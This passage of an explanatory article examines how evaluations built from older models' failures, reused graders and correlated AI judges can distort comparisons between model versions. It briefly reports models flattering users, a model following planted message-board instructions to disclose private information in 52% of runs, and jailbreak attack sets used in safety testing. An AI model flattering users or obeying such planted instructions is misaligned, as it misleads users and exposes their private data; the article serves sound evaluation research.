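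This check measures only the extra disadvantage to one family, because the other panel models still chose the sentences. It can also miss models that resemble the panel without being related to it. Qwen 3-235B scored lowest, and its developer had no model on the panel.

The effect on absolute scores was much larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 on linguist-checked sentences that had not been selected for difficulty and 0.36 on sentences that had. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.90 and 0.18. Some of the drop reflects harder grammar, but drops of 0.58 and 0.72 are far larger than the 0.11 that the worst-affected family lost because of the panel's make-up. The benchmark is therefore more useful for ranking models that are equally distant from the panel than for estimating how often any of them misses an error in ordinary text.

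### Models that write tests without having to fail them

Models can help build a benchmark without filtering it by their own failures. In *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used models to create web programming tasks, tests of whether the resulting software works, and attacks that check whether it is secure. They kept an attack if it succeeded against a vulnerable program and failed against a repaired one. They required at least one sample solution to pass all the functional tests, but they didn't require the models that helped write a task to fail it.

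The test for bias used two sets of 40 tasks, built with entirely different models. GPT-5 led the construction of the first set, with help from Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder. Gemini 3 Pro led the second, with help from Llama 3.3, Codestral and Grok 4. The two sets ranked models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that both worked and was secure.

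The second set might have been harder or easier than the first, so von Arx and colleagues used six models that had built neither set to estimate how scores on the two sets relate. The models that built the tasks did not score systematically better or worse on their own tasks than this relationship predicted.

That is good evidence against a large bias towards individual builders, but weaker evidence against a bias towards whole model families. All six control models come from developers whose other models helped to build one of the sets. For example, two are Claude models, and Claude 4 Sonnet helped to build the first set. If building a set affected a whole family, the control models would share the effect, and comparing the builders with them could hide it. Six models are also too few to reveal a small effect.

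### When the bias is large

For a category based on one logged failure, the size of the first layer depends on how often the model fails and how consistently it fails on the same prompts. The table shows how many points an identical model would seem to improve.

| Overall failure rate | Single-answer correlation 0.95 | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| 10% | 5 | 23 | 72 |
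| 1% | 5 | 25 | 79 |

Exam questions for small models belong near the top left, where the bias may be only a few points. Rare behaviours that depend heavily on chance belong near the bottom right. This is a particular concern for the sets of past failures that developers use in safety tests. An evaluator can find the right cell by running the old model twice on a random sample of prompts.

The second layer is small only if the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts. Consistent answers don't reduce it, as the Qwen pair showed. Comparing two other models on the old version's failures is safer than comparing either with the old version, provided one isn't more closely related to the old version than the other is. If one of them shares the old version's base model, the ranking may still be unfair.

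## Which published version comparisons are exposed?

Developers often test a new model on prompts that an older one handled badly, then publish the improvement. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance contains one such comparison. Four more come from the system cards, or safety reports, that OpenAI publishes with new models. Three are in the GPT-5.5 card and one is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

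| Test set | Why a prompt is in the set | Did older versions answer again? | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's guidance conversations | Earlier Claude models flattered the user | Apparently | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI's Production Benchmarks | OpenAI's existing models responded less than ideally | Yes | A language model |
| OpenAI's user-flagged errors | Users reported a factual error by an earlier model | Almost certainly | Not named |
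| OpenAI's fairness test | GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers | Yes, but there is no score for GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| OpenAI's fixed set of attacks | Attacker models wrote it to defeat earlier GPT models | Yes | Not named |

None of the five comparisons seems to rely on an old model's guaranteed 100% failure rate. The second layer of bias, which arises because different prompts are hard for different models, is harder to rule out.

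### Conversations that had already gone wrong

Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on any Claude response shares the conversation with Anthropic. Anthropic took the flattering conversations for its test from this feedback. Each tested model read part of a conversation and wrote the next reply, treating the earlier replies as its own. This technique, called prefilling, makes the test harder because Claude tries to stay consistent with what it has already written.

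In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 flattered the user half as often as Opus 4.6. It also flattered less across the other areas of personal guidance, as did another new model, Mythos Preview.

Anthropic graded the models on newly written replies, so Opus 4.6 probably had the same chance as Opus 4.7 to do better than the original. Whether the comparison is fair then depends on which models wrote the original conversations. In the post, Anthropic calls them only "prior generations of models". If they were all older than Opus 4.6, the halving is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.7 handles such conversations better. If many came from Opus 4.6, selection could explain some of the difference. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, two models that fail equally often overall would show the same halving if they shared about a third of their hard prompts, even after the old model answered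 again.

Anthropic also names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its automated grader but doesn't distinguish between finding flattering conversations and scoring the new replies. Staff checked a small subset of its grades by hand.

The error bars on Anthropic's chart are Wilson intervals, a standard margin of error for a percentage. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ replies are flattering, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

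The formula uses only the number of replies and the share that flattered. Its result is reliable only if the grader is right and the conversations are a fair sample of whatever the reader cares about. In the opening example, a Wilson interval for the old model's 500 flattering replies out of 500 would run from 99.2% to 100%, even if that model would flatter in only a tenth of those conversations on a second try. Separate intervals for two models also don't account for both having continued the same conversations. A paired analysis would do so by counting the conversations in which only one model flattered.

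Anthropic warns that the test measures behaviour "under deliberately adverse conditions", but the summary at the top of its post leaves this out. The summary reports the halving soon after stating that Claude flattered users in 25% of relationship conversations, so a reader could easily conclude that the rate has fallen to about 12%. The 25% came from a random sample of conversations, and a test on conversations chosen because they contained flattery can't show how that figure has changed.

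The new models' training may widen the gap between the test and ordinary use. Anthropic studied the kinds of user pushback that lead Claude to flatter people, then trained the new models on invented relationship conversations with the same patterns. Those patterns are probably common in the test conversations too, so the models may have improved more on the test than elsewhere. Anthropic says it can't tell how much this training contributed, because many other things changed between versions.

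*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a secondhand account of the Opus 4.7 system card, describes much less progress. The new model's sycophancy scores on Petri 2.0, Anthropic's automated audit tool, were very similar to those of earlier Claude models. Petri scores combine how often a model flatters with how severely, so this result doesn't contradict the halving, but it is a reason not to generalise from it.

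### Recovering from an older model's mistakes

In an earlier post about users' wellbeing, Anthropic explained the limits of prefilling more clearly. It had newer models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm and mental health struggles that older Claude models had sometimes handled less appropriately. Anthropic wrote that this measures whether a newer model can recover from the mistakes of a "less aligned version of itself", not how likely Claude is to respond well from the start of a conversation.

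The post also gives results from two tests that did not use old models' conversations. Each figure is the share of appropriate responses.

| Test on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 1.4 points |
| Longer test conversations | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| Continuing older models' real conversations | 36% | 91% | 55 points |

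Opus 4.5 did better on every test, so the improvement is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the test. Anthropic calls the last test harder, but only Opus 4.1 did much worse on it than on the longer test conversations, and Opus 4.5 did slightly better. This would be expected if the last test's conversations came from Opus 4.1 or similar models, though the tests also differ in other ways.

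Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy on a broad set of older conversations, this time without picking out the bad responses. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. In simulated conversations, however, all three had scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy. Anthropic thinks Haiku did best because its training emphasised pushing back, which users could sometimes find excessive. A model that avoids flattery in its own conversations can evidently still struggle to stop once a conversation is full of it.

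### OpenAI's hard cases

The GPT-5.5 card gives Production Benchmarks scores for four versions. Each score is the percentage of responses that contained no content forbidden by OpenAI's policies.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
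| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Violence | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 |

It isn't clear which models' failures shaped this set. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) described the benchmark as new, so the benchmark's first version can't have used failures from any of the four models in the table. If the set hasn't changed since then, the table compares later models on their predecessors' hard cases, which is relatively safe.

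But OpenAI may have changed the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the two later cards don't name the "existing models" whose weak responses shaped the tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its datasets and graders change over time. GPT-5.1 has the lowest score in seven of the nine categories. That could be because later models are safer, or because OpenAI added cases that GPT-5.1 got wrong.

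The declines are easier to interpret than the gains. A test set made from older models' failures usually favours newer models, so selection is unlikely to explain a newer model's lower score. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six categories. OpenAI traced the fall in the hate score to translation requests that its grader had wrongly marked as violations. It offers no specific explanation for the fall in extremism, where GPT-5.5 was the first of the four versions to score below 100%.

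OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 performs on par with GPT-5.4, and that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant". It doesn't say which regressions are significant or how many prompts each category contains. A fall from 100% to 92.5% on extremism prompts could easily be chance if there were 40 prompts, because it would mean three failures, but not if there were 400, because it would mean 30.

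All three recent cards warn against applying these error rates to average traffic, so readers shouldn't expect GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content in 18% of ordinary conversations about harassment. The warning doesn't cover whether the difference between two versions would be similar on ordinary traffic, or even have the same sign. OpenAI nevertheless says in the Astra card that it includes older models' scores "to shed light on relative performance", a comparison that selection can distort.

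### Errors that users reported

Another test in the GPT-5.5 card uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, and that its responses contain an error 3% less often. It attributes the gap between these figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

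The first figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a 23% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of false claims fell by 23%, which is how it reported factual accuracy for GPT-5.

Suppose it does mean that, and GPT-5.4 makes 20 claims per response, each with an independent 5% chance of being false. About 64% of its responses will contain at least one error. If 3.85% of GPT-5.5's claims are false and the share of responses with an error falls by only 3%, to about 62%, then GPT-5.5 must make about 25 claims per response. A person who reads the whole answer would meet almost as many false claims as before, about 0.95 on average instead of 1. The error rate per claim looks much better largely because GPT-5.5 adds more true claims.

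GPT-5.4 almost certainly answered these prompts again, because the flagged conversations came from users of several earlier models and OpenAI needed GPT-5.4's answer to each one. But if some of the flagged errors were GPT-5.4's own, the set would still put it at a disadvantage. That disadvantage alone could explain an improvement as small as 3%. The set also depends on what users notice, so it will contain more obvious mistakes than subtle ones and miss many errors on subjects users know little about.

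In the Astra card, OpenAI also measures how often a model repeats the specific error that the user flagged. Astra does so significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure is useful for checking whether OpenAI has fixed a known fault, but it is a more circular way to compare versions. If a treaty dates from 1922 and the old model said 1921, a new model that says 1923 avoids the flagged error but is still wrong. Any model that contributed errors to the set is also at a disadvantage, because it is more likely than a different model to repeat its own mistakes. OpenAI also reports the ordinary error rate, which is substantially lower for Astra too.

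### Dividing by ten

The fairness test in the GPT-5.5 card measures harmful stereotyping. A user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o grades how the responses differ. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. It intended these prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides each model's result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use.

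After division, the scores are 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. Lower is better.

A divisor of ten is right for a model only if it is ten times as biased on these prompts as it is in ordinary use. That might be true of GPT-4o-mini, but there is no reason for it to be true of every later model. The earlier covariance formula shows what the divisor depends on. If a prompt's chance of entering the set is proportional to GPT-4o-mini's rate of biased answers on it, $p_A$, then the correct divisor for a model with rates $p_B$ is

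$$k_B = 1 + \frac{\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{\text{mean}(p_A)\,\text{mean}(p_B)}$$

If the two models' biases are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the correct divisor is 1. The table uses invented rates to show how dividing by ten can give the wrong result.

| Model | Biased answers in ordinary use | On the chosen prompts | Estimate after dividing by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1% | 10% | 1% |
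| Half as biased on every prompt | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Equally biased, but on unrelated prompts | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Better on these prompts, worse elsewhere | 2% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Less biased overall, but no better on these prompts | 0.5% | 10% | 1% |

In the fourth row, bias in ordinary use doubles, but the estimate falls by 60%. In the last row, that bias halves, but the estimate stays the same.

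The divisor of ten could be wrong even for GPT-4o-mini. If OpenAI calculated it from the same responses it used to choose the prompts, regression to the mean would make GPT-4o-mini show less bias on a second run, and the correct divisor would be smaller.

Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so GPT-5.5 scores 27% higher than GPT-5.4 with or without the division. But if the correct divisor were 10 for GPT-5.4 and 12.7 for GPT-5.5, the two would be equally biased in ordinary use. OpenAI claims only that GPT-5.5 is on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two. That claim doesn't depend on the divisor, but the scores do, because they are meant to estimate how biased each model is outside the test.

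### Attacks written for earlier models

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. For the Astra card, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models that were told to defeat past GPT models. It then measured how often each version refused to give unsafe help. Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often.

OpenAI calls the older models' lower scores "expected" because the prompts were meant to defeat earlier models. This caveat is better than most because it addresses the difference between versions as well as the error rate. OpenAI also believes that Astra's high scores reflect its robustness training, but some of the difference may instead exist because attackers looked for weaknesses in older models, and Astra has different ones.

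Half the prompts came from a held-out attacker, which OpenAI had not used to produce training data. These prompts help show whether Astra resists attacks in general or only those in the style of the attackers used in its training. The comparison with older models is still unfair if the held-out attacker was also trying to defeat those models.

A fairer comparison would let the attacker adapt to each model, as OpenAI's second jailbreak test does. Its attackers read each answer and change their approach over several turns. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, and OpenAI had not used these attackers in training. These results are stronger evidence than those from the fixed set that Astra is more robust.

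Another comparison in the card may have a similar weakness. OpenAI put models in a simulated setting with a message board containing instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says it "repeatedly revised" the test to bring out this behaviour, but doesn't say which model it tried the revisions on. If it was Sol, the 52% partly reflects how long OpenAI kept revising. In another test, both models continued 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own coding traffic, and a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. That relative difference is much smaller, though this test also covered other kinds of misbehaviour.

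### The case for collecting failures

One good reason to build tests from failures is that serious problems are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses to ordinary traffic, or roughly one in 1,800, would be flagged as potentially breaking its harassment policy. On the Production Benchmarks, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses in the harassment category failed.

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate, using an ordinary test at the 5% level. The developer would need about 84,000 responses from each model if the starting rate were 0.056%, but only about 225 if it were 17.8%. A team that needs to know by tomorrow whether a change in training has helped may find only the smaller test practical.

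That efficiency doesn't show how much the rate has changed in ordinary use. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the harassment score on the Production Benchmarks improved from 79.0% to 82.2%, but OpenAI's estimate of the harassment rate in ordinary traffic rose from about 0.047% of responses to 0.056%. The two estimates used traffic from different periods, and OpenAI warns that its method is still experimental. GPT-5.5 may therefore not be worse in ordinary use, but the benchmark score isn't enough to conclude that it is better.

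Another reason is that easy tests stop being informative. OpenAI created the Production Benchmarks because its recent models scored almost perfectly on an older test of forbidden content, which no longer showed small changes in safety. A harder test can show such changes, and its results sometimes resemble those in real use. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy both on fixed conversations that could elicit a bad response and in a random sample of live responses. The main model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's on the fixed conversations. In live use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. That agreement is encouraging, although OpenAI doesn't say that it chose the fixed conversations because GPT-4o had failed on them.

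Past failures also make good regression tests, which check that old faults haven't come back. OpenAI uses such tests to check that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. For this purpose the developer needs only the new model's result, so an unfair comparison with the old one doesn't matter.

A new set of failures can't reveal everything an update has broken, because it leaves out the prompts the old model handled well. It becomes better at revealing new faults as it ages. By the time OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, its recent models were passing most of the Production Benchmarks and all of the extremism prompts, so a new fault could show up.

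These arguments justify using the Production Benchmarks as a warning system and the fixed jailbreak set as a check that Astra withstands attacks aimed at its predecessors. They also justify testing GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged, provided readers take the 23% and 3% as results for known problem areas. They don't justify the fairness test's divisor, which turns a result on difficult prompts into an estimate for ordinary ones. They support Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 is better at breaking out of a flattering conversation, but not a claim that it flatters people half as often when they ask for relationship advice.

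## Why are fresh responses not enough when the same grader is used twice?

Fresh responses correct for the old model's bad luck but not for the grader's mistakes. When an evaluator uses the same grader to find the old model's failures and to score the new responses, the grader's mistakes help decide which prompts enter the set, and many of those mistakes can recur in the scores.

Suppose an old model gives 1,000 responses, of which 20 are real failures. The grader catches all 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. The evaluator keeps the 69 flagged responses. The grader was wrong about 71% of these, compared with 4.9% of the original 1,000.

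The problem is worst for rare failures. If 200 of the 1,000 responses were real failures, the same grader would flag 240, and 83% of those would be real failures. If only two were, it would flag about 52, and 4% of those would be real failures.

### Which mistakes come back

Some of the 49 false flags are due to chance. A language model grader may label the same reply differently on two runs, or the old model may have used an unlucky phrase that it wouldn't repeat. Most of these flags disappear when the old model answers again.

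Other false flags are caused by the prompt. A grader that flags any reply containing a slur will flag every faithful translation of a hateful text that contains one, whichever model translates it. A model's style can also cause false flags. If the grader misclassifies warmth as flattery and the old model is reliably warm, the grader will flag the old model's fresh responses too.

The table shows the share of the 69 prompts that the grader would flag if both models answered them again. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the old model fails on the same 20 prompts every time, and that the new model fails on either those 20 or none of them.

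| Cause of the 49 false flags | Old model | New model, no better | New model, all 20 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33% | 33% | 5% |
| The prompt | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| The old model's style | 100% | 29% | 0% |
| No false flags (correct grading) | 29% | 29% | 0% |

Grading errors triggered by the prompt make progress look smaller than it is. The new model's measured failure rate falls by less than a third, even though it has fixed every real failure. Errors triggered by the old model's style are more dangerous for a comparison, because they make a new model that is no better appear to have removed 71% of the failures just by writing differently.

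Rerunning the old model wouldn't expose either problem. It would score 100% again, and an evaluator could easily take that as proof that the original failures were genuine. Run splitting has the same weakness if one grader labels all the runs.

### Faulty tests among the hard problems

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. The grader is a set of automated tests, and a model solves a task only if its code passes all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

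They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one, a program has to read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so many valid solutions fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

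The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, so it can't show how much the selection raised the share of faulty tests. But a test that rejects correct code will tend to put its task among the failures. Faulty tests remained even though three experts had reviewed every task before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

Because o3 attempted each task 64 times, luck in its answers can explain little of this. More attempts would only have confirmed that o3 kept failing tests that reject good solutions.

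Such faults can also favour one version over another. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model referred to the software's release notes and correctly placed a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't specify. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the full set, and the best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. A comparison of o3 and GPT-5.2 on o3's failures would therefore partly measure which model had seen the answers.

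### A fall caused by translations

Another example is GPT-5.5's low hate score on the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI attributed to translation requests that broke no policy. The grading error remained even though GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had both written new responses.

If the grader had flagged every reply to those requests, it would have lowered both scores equally, so the two versions probably handled the requests differently. For example, GPT-5.5 may have translated more of the text, though OpenAI doesn't say.

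OpenAI found this error by looking into a bad result. The system card mentions no similar check on the categories where GPT-5.5 improved, although false flags against GPT-5.4 could have exaggerated those gains. An evaluator who rechecks only disappointing scores will tend to miss errors that make results look better than they are.

Representative prompts don't remove the problem either. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's grader flagged more fabricated facts in GPT-5.5's responses than in GPT-5.4's. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false positives, and that these may have affected the two versions differently.

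### When a test helps define the disease

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they check a test's accuracy by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. If the test is part of that standard, the result is incorporation bias, which makes the test look too accurate, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. The bias inflates both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test catches, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears.

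In *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*, Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016) estimated the size of the bias for a spinal-fluid test used to diagnose Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. Only an autopsy can settle the diagnosis, and few patients have one. Doctors diagnose living patients from their symptoms and several tests, including the spinal-fluid test itself.

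Karch and colleagues simulated groups of 5,000 patients under 378 sets of assumptions. In the case they considered most realistic, 4,500 patients did not have the disease, and the test was wrongly positive for 1,350 of them. The combined diagnosis also misdiagnosed 400 of those 1,350 people, so the test's errors on them counted as correct results. The test's specificity came out about 5 percentage points too high. Under other assumptions, it was as much as 20 points too high.

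This problem is more extreme when an evaluator uses the same grader twice, because the grader's first label is the entire reference standard.

The bias can be even worse in a comparison. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two tests against an imperfect standard. The estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity was strongly biased only when one test shared many errors with the standard and the other did not. For model versions, the equivalent is a grader whose mistakes are tied to the old model's style.

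Medical studies still run this risk. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a newer blood test for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the older test used for comparison also helped determine which babies were infected. Only 2 of the 18 reported whether the people interpreting one test knew the results of the other.

### How to label independently

Independent labelling means that a second grader, whose errors are unrelated to the first grader's, labels the same outcome. The evaluator first writes down what counts as a failure. She then removes model names, shuffles the two versions' responses together, and hides the categories and the first grader's labels from the second grader.

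Blinding matters because a positive first result can make people search harder for a problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study that compared ultrasound with X-ray images of veins but did not report whether the people reading the X-rays already knew the ultrasound results. Blinding can't be perfect when grading language models, since a grader may recognise a version by its style.

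The second grader also needs a random sample of responses that the first grader did not flag. In the example, the evaluator would learn nothing about failures the first grader missed if she checked only the 69 flagged responses. Suppose she also checks 100 of the 931 unflagged responses and finds no failures. The other 831 could still contain about 25 failures, in which case the first grader caught fewer than half of the total.

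She must then correct for having checked flagged and unflagged responses at different rates. Of the 169 responses with a second label, 149 are good, and the first grader cleared 100 of those, which gives an unweighted specificity of 67%. But each unflagged response in her sample represents 9.31 in the full set. After weighting, the grader cleared 931 of 980 good responses, which gives the correct specificity of 95%.

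Karch and colleagues found the same error when they counted only autopsied patients. Autopsies were more common when the test and the combined diagnosis disagreed, so the autopsied group included 54% of the test's false positives but only 21% of its true negatives. This made a specificity of 70% look like about 47%.

The evaluator should report how often the graders agreed, but raw agreement is misleading when failures are rare. If the second grader is always right and labels all 1,000 responses, the two agree on 95.1% of them. They would agree on 91.4% by chance alone, given how often each one flags a response. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

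$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.951 - 0.914}{1 - 0.914} \approx 0.43$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.43 shows the problem with this grader much more clearly than 95.1% does.

Several people should label at least part of the sample, because the second grader can be unreliable too. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* found that when medical experts' readings are inconsistent, uncorrected estimates of a test's sensitivity and specificity are too low.

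### Correcting the rates

Once the evaluator knows the first grader's sensitivity and specificity, she can correct the failure rates it reports on responses that nobody has rechecked. Write $\pi$ for the true failure rate, $q$ for the share of responses flagged, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity. The flagged responses consist of real failures that the grader caught and good responses that it wrongly flagged:

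$$q = Se \times \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.069, $Se$ is 1 and $Sp$ is 0.95:

$$\pi = \frac{0.069 + 0.95 - 1}{1 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.019}{0.95} = 0.02$$

This recovers the 20 real failures in 1,000. When failures are rare, however, a small error in the measured specificity changes the estimate a lot. If the evaluator had measured specificity as 94%, her estimate would be about 1%, and if she had measured 96%, it would be about 3%.

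She also has to measure the grader's accuracy separately for each version. Suppose the new model also has 20 real failures in 1,000 responses, but it writes in a plainer style and the grader wrongly flags only 1% of its good responses. The grader then flags about 30 responses, so the reported failure rate falls from 6.9% to 3.0%. If she corrects each rate using that version's own specificity, both are 2%. If she used the average specificity of 97% for both, the corrected rates would be about 4% for the old model and zero for the new one, which would slightly widen the false difference.

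Accuracy measured on ordinary prompts doesn't carry over to a set of selected failures either. If the old model's 49 false flags all recur, the grader's specificity on those 69 prompts is zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, because the grader flags every response, good or bad. The only solution is to replace the grader's labels, which is practical for 69 prompts.

### Would another language model do?

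A second language model is cheaper than a team of people, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

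Kim and colleagues also used some of these models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Using such a judge could hide part of a new version's improvement. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against correct answers, much as the evaluator does when she measures specificity for each version.

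Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Although these three models came from different companies, their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.42 among three Gemini models.

If two graders each have an error rate of $p$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that one repeats a given error by the other is $p + \rho(1-p)$. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, that chance is about 60%, so a second model would confirm about 29 of the 49 false flags in the example. If it also confirmed the 20 real failures, the evaluator would conclude that 71% of the flagged responses were real failures, when the true figure is 29%.

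The errors of smaller models that anyone can download were much less correlated with those of the leading models, at 0.07 on average. But this is of limited use because the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time. One of them would still repeat roughly 45% of a leading model's errors and would disagree with about a third of the correct labels.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. For $n$ graders whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard estimate of how many independent votes they are worth is

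$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. Even so, differences in item difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall.

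*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Changing the model family helped somewhat, as the average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

Two graders can also share errors because they read the same part of a response. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, studied a score meant to detect when one model refuses a request and another does not. The score used only the first 50 characters of each response. It matched a keyword label taken from the same 50 characters almost perfectly, at 0.985 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It matched a judgment of the full responses much less well, at 0.592. In 11 of the 13 pairs that the keyword label marked as disagreements, the models began their responses differently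 but made the same decision about whether to refuse.

Weon and Kang warn that their conclusion about this refusal test depends on how the judge labelled a few contested cases. They found the same pattern in a more controlled experiment on factual questions, where the gap between the two kinds of agreement was 0.184 at 50 characters and no more than 0.045 from 120 characters onward.

A second model can therefore help sort large numbers of responses, but its agreement with the first isn't enough to validate either. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. For a judgment such as whether a reply is flattering, those labels usually have to come from people.

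### People's standards change too

Human graders can become stricter over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. They analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

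For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month among repeat voters, so a changing audience can't be the whole explanation. The trend also persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

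Chen and colleagues looked separately at 18 models with many votes. Seventeen seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise in "both are bad" votes was 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then estimated each month's change in strictness from pairs that did not include that model. When they subtracted this change, the average rise fell to 0.19 points a month.

The votes come from people who chose to visit the site, and they end in August 2024, so the drift may be larger or smaller for paid graders today. The data also don't show whether the drift comes from higher expectations or closer reading.

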